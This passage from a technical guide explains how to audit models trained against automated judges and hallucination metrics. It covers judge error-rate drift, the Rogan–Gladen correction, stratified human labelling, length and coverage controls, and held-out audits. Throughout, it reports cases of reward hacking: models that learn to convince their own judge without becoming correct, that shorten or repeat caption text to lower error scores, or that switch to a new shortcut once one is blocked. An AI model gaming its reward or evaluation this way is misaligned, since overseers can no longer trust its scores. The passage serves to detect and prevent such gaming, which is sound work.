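|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% | 5% | 12% |
| Misses more | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Misses more, no false alarms | 50% | 0% | 28% |
| Misses most | 35% | 5% | 30% |

If the judge is as accurate as it was before training, the model has improved by 18 points, more than the raw scores increased. If the judge now catches only half of the unfaithful answers, the improvement is 10 points. If it catches only 35 percent, the model has not improved.

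Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured a shift of this kind. Zhou had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school arithmetic problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, then trained it on those verdicts with DPO. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while true accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. In one run, the judge accepted 65 percent of wrong answers before training and 91 percent afterwards. It accepted about 96 percent of right answers both times.

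Correcting the final score with the old error rates would have given an estimated true accuracy of (0.938 − 0.651) ÷ (0.964 − 0.651), or 92 percent, when the real figure was 20 percent.

Zhou's setup made this failure unusually likely. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for training to make convincing. The gap between the judge's score and true accuracy was 74 points without reasoning and about 9 points with it. A faithfulness judge also has a document or photograph to check against, which may make it harder to fool. But the result shows that a judge's error rates can change a great deal within one training project.

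A correction can even leave two models ranked in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' grades with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95 percent interval of 19 to 49 points.

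The correction divides by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, a quantity called Youden's J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. In the worked example, J falls from 0.75 to 0.45 if the judge starts to miss half of the unfaithful answers. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with a confidence interval for the difference. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the judge treats both models alike. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero, but the shared correction still produced a gap of 6 to 9 points between two models that were practically tied.

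The formula sometimes returns an impossible value, which is at least easy to notice. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies were above 100 percent. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations where a judge found no defects but people confirmed 23. The formula can't recover a true rate from an apparent rate of zero, because the result is always zero or negative.

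### Sampling labels for the correction

Annotators have to label the trained model's own answers, because labels on older answers can't reveal new errors by the judge. To estimate the judge's error rates, they need to find both unfaithful answers that it caught and ones that it missed. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten truly faithful answers and ten truly unfaithful ones, then labelling more of whichever type adds more uncertainty to the result.

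In practice nobody knows an answer's true type before reading it. A team can instead sample separately from the answers the judge flagged and those it passed, then scale each group back to its full size. Suppose the judge flags 280 of 2,000 answers, the 14 percent in the example:

| Judge's verdict | Answers | Labelled | Found unfaithful | Estimated unfaithful in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
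| Flagged | 280 | 50 | 36 | 202 |
| Passed | 1,720 | 150 | 17 | 195 |

An estimated 397 of the 2,000 answers are unfaithful, or about 20 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 15 to 25. The judge caught 202 of them, a catch rate of about 51 percent, with an interval of 39 to 63. Its original catch rate was 80 percent, so the judge has become worse at catching errors, though the model has probably improved too. Dividing the raw counts, 36 by 53, would give a misleading catch rate of 68 percent, because the team deliberately labelled a larger share of the flagged answers than of the unflagged ones.

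The labelling form shouldn't show the judge's verdict. The form used for *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) did, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls annotators towards agreeing with the judge. Having too few labels can also produce impossible corrected rates. In the same paper, three of four corrected rates fell below zero when there were only three labelled examples of one type in a film catalogue.

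Once a team has fresh labels, it may not need the Rogan–Gladen formula. In the example, labelling 200 randomly chosen answers and ignoring the judge would give an interval of about ±5.5 points, compared with ±4.7 for the two-group sample. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. None was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than using the same number of human labels directly.

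Another option is prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge's scores to reduce noise. On the biology questions, Fiedler found that it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. The formula is most useful for checkpoints between two rounds of labelling, as long as the judge's error rates are similar in both rounds.

### Controlling for length and coverage

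Studies of methods that adjust a model while it writes, without training it, have tried three controls that would work equally well after training.

One is to count false objects per 100 tokens. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, calculated this rate for LLaVA-1.5:

rate = 100 × false object mentions ÷ tokens written

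With their method, the rate of false objects per 100 tokens fell from 1.12 to 0.58 when they pooled all captions, and from 1.03 to 0.66 when they averaged the captions' separate rates. The improvement therefore doesn't come only from writing fewer words. But coverage fell from 80.6 to 72.0 percent, which the rate doesn't reflect. A model can also lower the rate by padding. A 50-token caption with one false object has a rate of 2, and adding 50 tokens about the pleasant atmosphere halves it. If errors cluster late in captions, stopping early also lowers the rate, even though the remaining text is no more accurate.

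The second control is to cut all captions to the same length. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (Wu, Zhang and Song, 2026) recalculated CHAIRs using only the first 64 tokens of each caption.

| Model | Full captions, before | Full captions, after | First 64 tokens, before | First 64 tokens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6% | 35.8% | 43.4% | 30.8% |
| Qwen-VL | 50.8% | 38.0% | 30.4% | 28.4% |

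After truncation, LLaVA-1.5 kept much of its gain, but Qwen-VL's shrank from 12.8 points to 2.0, and its CHAIRi became slightly worse, rising from 9.80 to 9.95 percent. Most of Qwen-VL's gain therefore came from the later parts of its captions. The model may have stopped sooner or made fewer mistakes there, but truncation can't show which because it discards that text.

Wu and colleagues also found a problem that neither of these controls would detect. A method called PAI lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRi from 17.8 to 10.1 percent, but the captions contained 16 times as many repeated six-word sequences. One caption repeatedly stated that the scissors were on a table. Such repetition lowers CHAIRi and would lower the rate per 100 tokens too. Counting each object once per caption solves the problem for CHAIRi, and reporting the share of repeated sequences reveals repetition in general.

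The third control is a minimum level of coverage. In *Adaptive Residual-Update Steering for Low-Overhead Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision Language Models*, Zou, Gao and colleagues (2026) considered only settings that kept at least 95 percent of the original model's recall, both when tuning their method and when comparing it with others. Within that limit, they lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 48.6 to 39.5 percent. Yu and colleagues' method would fail this test because it kept only 89 percent of the original coverage. Every CHAIR-DPO run on LLaVA-1.5-7B reported above would also fail, although the best one kept 94 percent of its coverage on AMBER.

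The 95 percent floor is a convention, and the right floor depends on how many false objects the model removes for the true ones it loses. If a set of captions mentions 80 true objects, the floor allows the model to drop four of them. That loss is worth accepting if the model also drops ten false objects, but not if it drops only one. Coverage also counts only listed objects, so a model could stop mentioning true objects outside the list without lowering its coverage.

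Another simple test is to ask the original model for captions as short as the trained model's. If those captions have as few errors and cover as much, changing the prompt works as well as the training did.

### False objects outside the list

To check whether false objects on the metric's list have been replaced by ones that aren't on it, annotators can mark every false object in a sample of captions and note whether it is listed. Suppose false listed objects fall from 60 to 20 per 100 captions while false unlisted ones rise from 40 to 75. The listed count falls by two thirds, but the total falls only from 100 to 95. ALOHa and OpenCHAIR could automate part of this work, with the errors described earlier.

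A team that controls the reward can also build a test into the training. Before training starts, the team randomly removes 20 of the 80 object classes from the reward's list and keeps them for the audit. If false mentions of the 60 rewarded classes fall by half and those of the 20 reserved classes by only a tenth, the model has mostly learned which words to avoid. A similar fall in both groups would suggest that the model relies more on the image. Random selection makes the comparison fair, but it still covers only objects, not colours or relations.

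### Other judges and other evidence

If the reward came from a judge, the audit needs one from a different model family. This helps less than one might hope. Zhou had other models grade the arithmetic answers, and all of them accepted more of the wrong answers after training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
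| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama unanimous | 44% | 55% |

Llama's error rate changed least, so a judge from a different model family can still provide some warning, but even a unanimous panel passed more than half of the wrong answers. Conversely, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges share a tendency to underrate correct answers, the trained model learns to refuse, and that using a jury doesn't remove the effect.

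Changing how the judge works made a much bigger difference. In Zhou's tests, a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72 percent of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's, it accepted about 1 percent. For captions, the judge could list the photograph's contents before reading the description. That may work less well, because a photograph has many correct descriptions and the judge's list will leave things out.

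The audit should also use different evidence from the reward. If the reward relied on an object detector, the audit can use human annotations or the photograph itself. For factuality, a second source such as Wikipedia can replace web search results. This change reversed one of the comparisons by Amatya and colleagues. If a gain disappears with the new evidence, annotators should read a sample of the disputed claims, since the new source may be less complete.

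### Deciding what to do

These tests are easier to apply honestly if the team writes down its decision rules before training, including the coverage floor and the smallest gain on human labels that would justify using the new model.

The team can accept the gain if faithfulness also improves under the other method and in the human labels, coverage stays above the floor, and the length controls don't explain the result. The judge's error rates can change, as long as the team reports the human-labelled improvement. In the worked example, it should report a fall from 30 to 20 percent, not from 27.5 to 14.

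Changing the reward makes sense when the tests reveal a particular shortcut. A coverage score can counter short captions, and a longer object list or a claim checker can counter false objects outside the vocabulary. The team should then restart from the original model, because the trained one has already learned the shortcut. It also has to rerun all the tests. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one shortcut with a rule and repeated the training, the model exploited another.

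If scores from the human labels and the other method rose at first and then fell while the target metric kept rising, the team should stop training earlier. When the measures are noisy, choosing a checkpoint from before those scores diverge from the target metric is safer than looking for their exact peak.

The metric should no longer serve as a reward if no checkpoint shows a worthwhile gain in the human labels, or if each repair leads to a new shortcut. The same applies when most answers already have a perfect score, since the few remaining differences may come mainly from the metric's mistakes. The metric may still be useful for comparing models not trained on it.

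### Keeping a measure held out

Each of these decisions makes a held-out measure less independent. Choosing the checkpoint with the best held-out score favors checkpoints that scored well by luck, just as it does with the target metric. Among ten equally faithful checkpoints whose scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will score about 3 points above average, so the team shouldn't report that score as its final result.

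Revising the reward has a similar effect, even though the model never trains on the held-out measure. A team that keeps only the revisions that improve a particular judge's score is optimising for that judge by hand. After enough rounds, the reward may favour whatever the judge fails to detect.

A team needs at least two measures besides the target metric. The team can use the first as often as it likes to choose checkpoints and revise the reward. The second is a final audit, with its own inputs and human labels, which the team runs once on the model it has already chosen. Someone outside the training team should keep the audit's inputs and labels and record each use.

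If the model fails the audit and the team changes the reward in response, that audit has become part of the selection process, and the next model needs a new one. New photographs will remove the effect of chance in the previous sample, but they won't expose a model that has adapted to the weaknesses of the judge or word list if the audit still uses the same one. The new audit should therefore also use a different method, or rely on people who read the answers in full.
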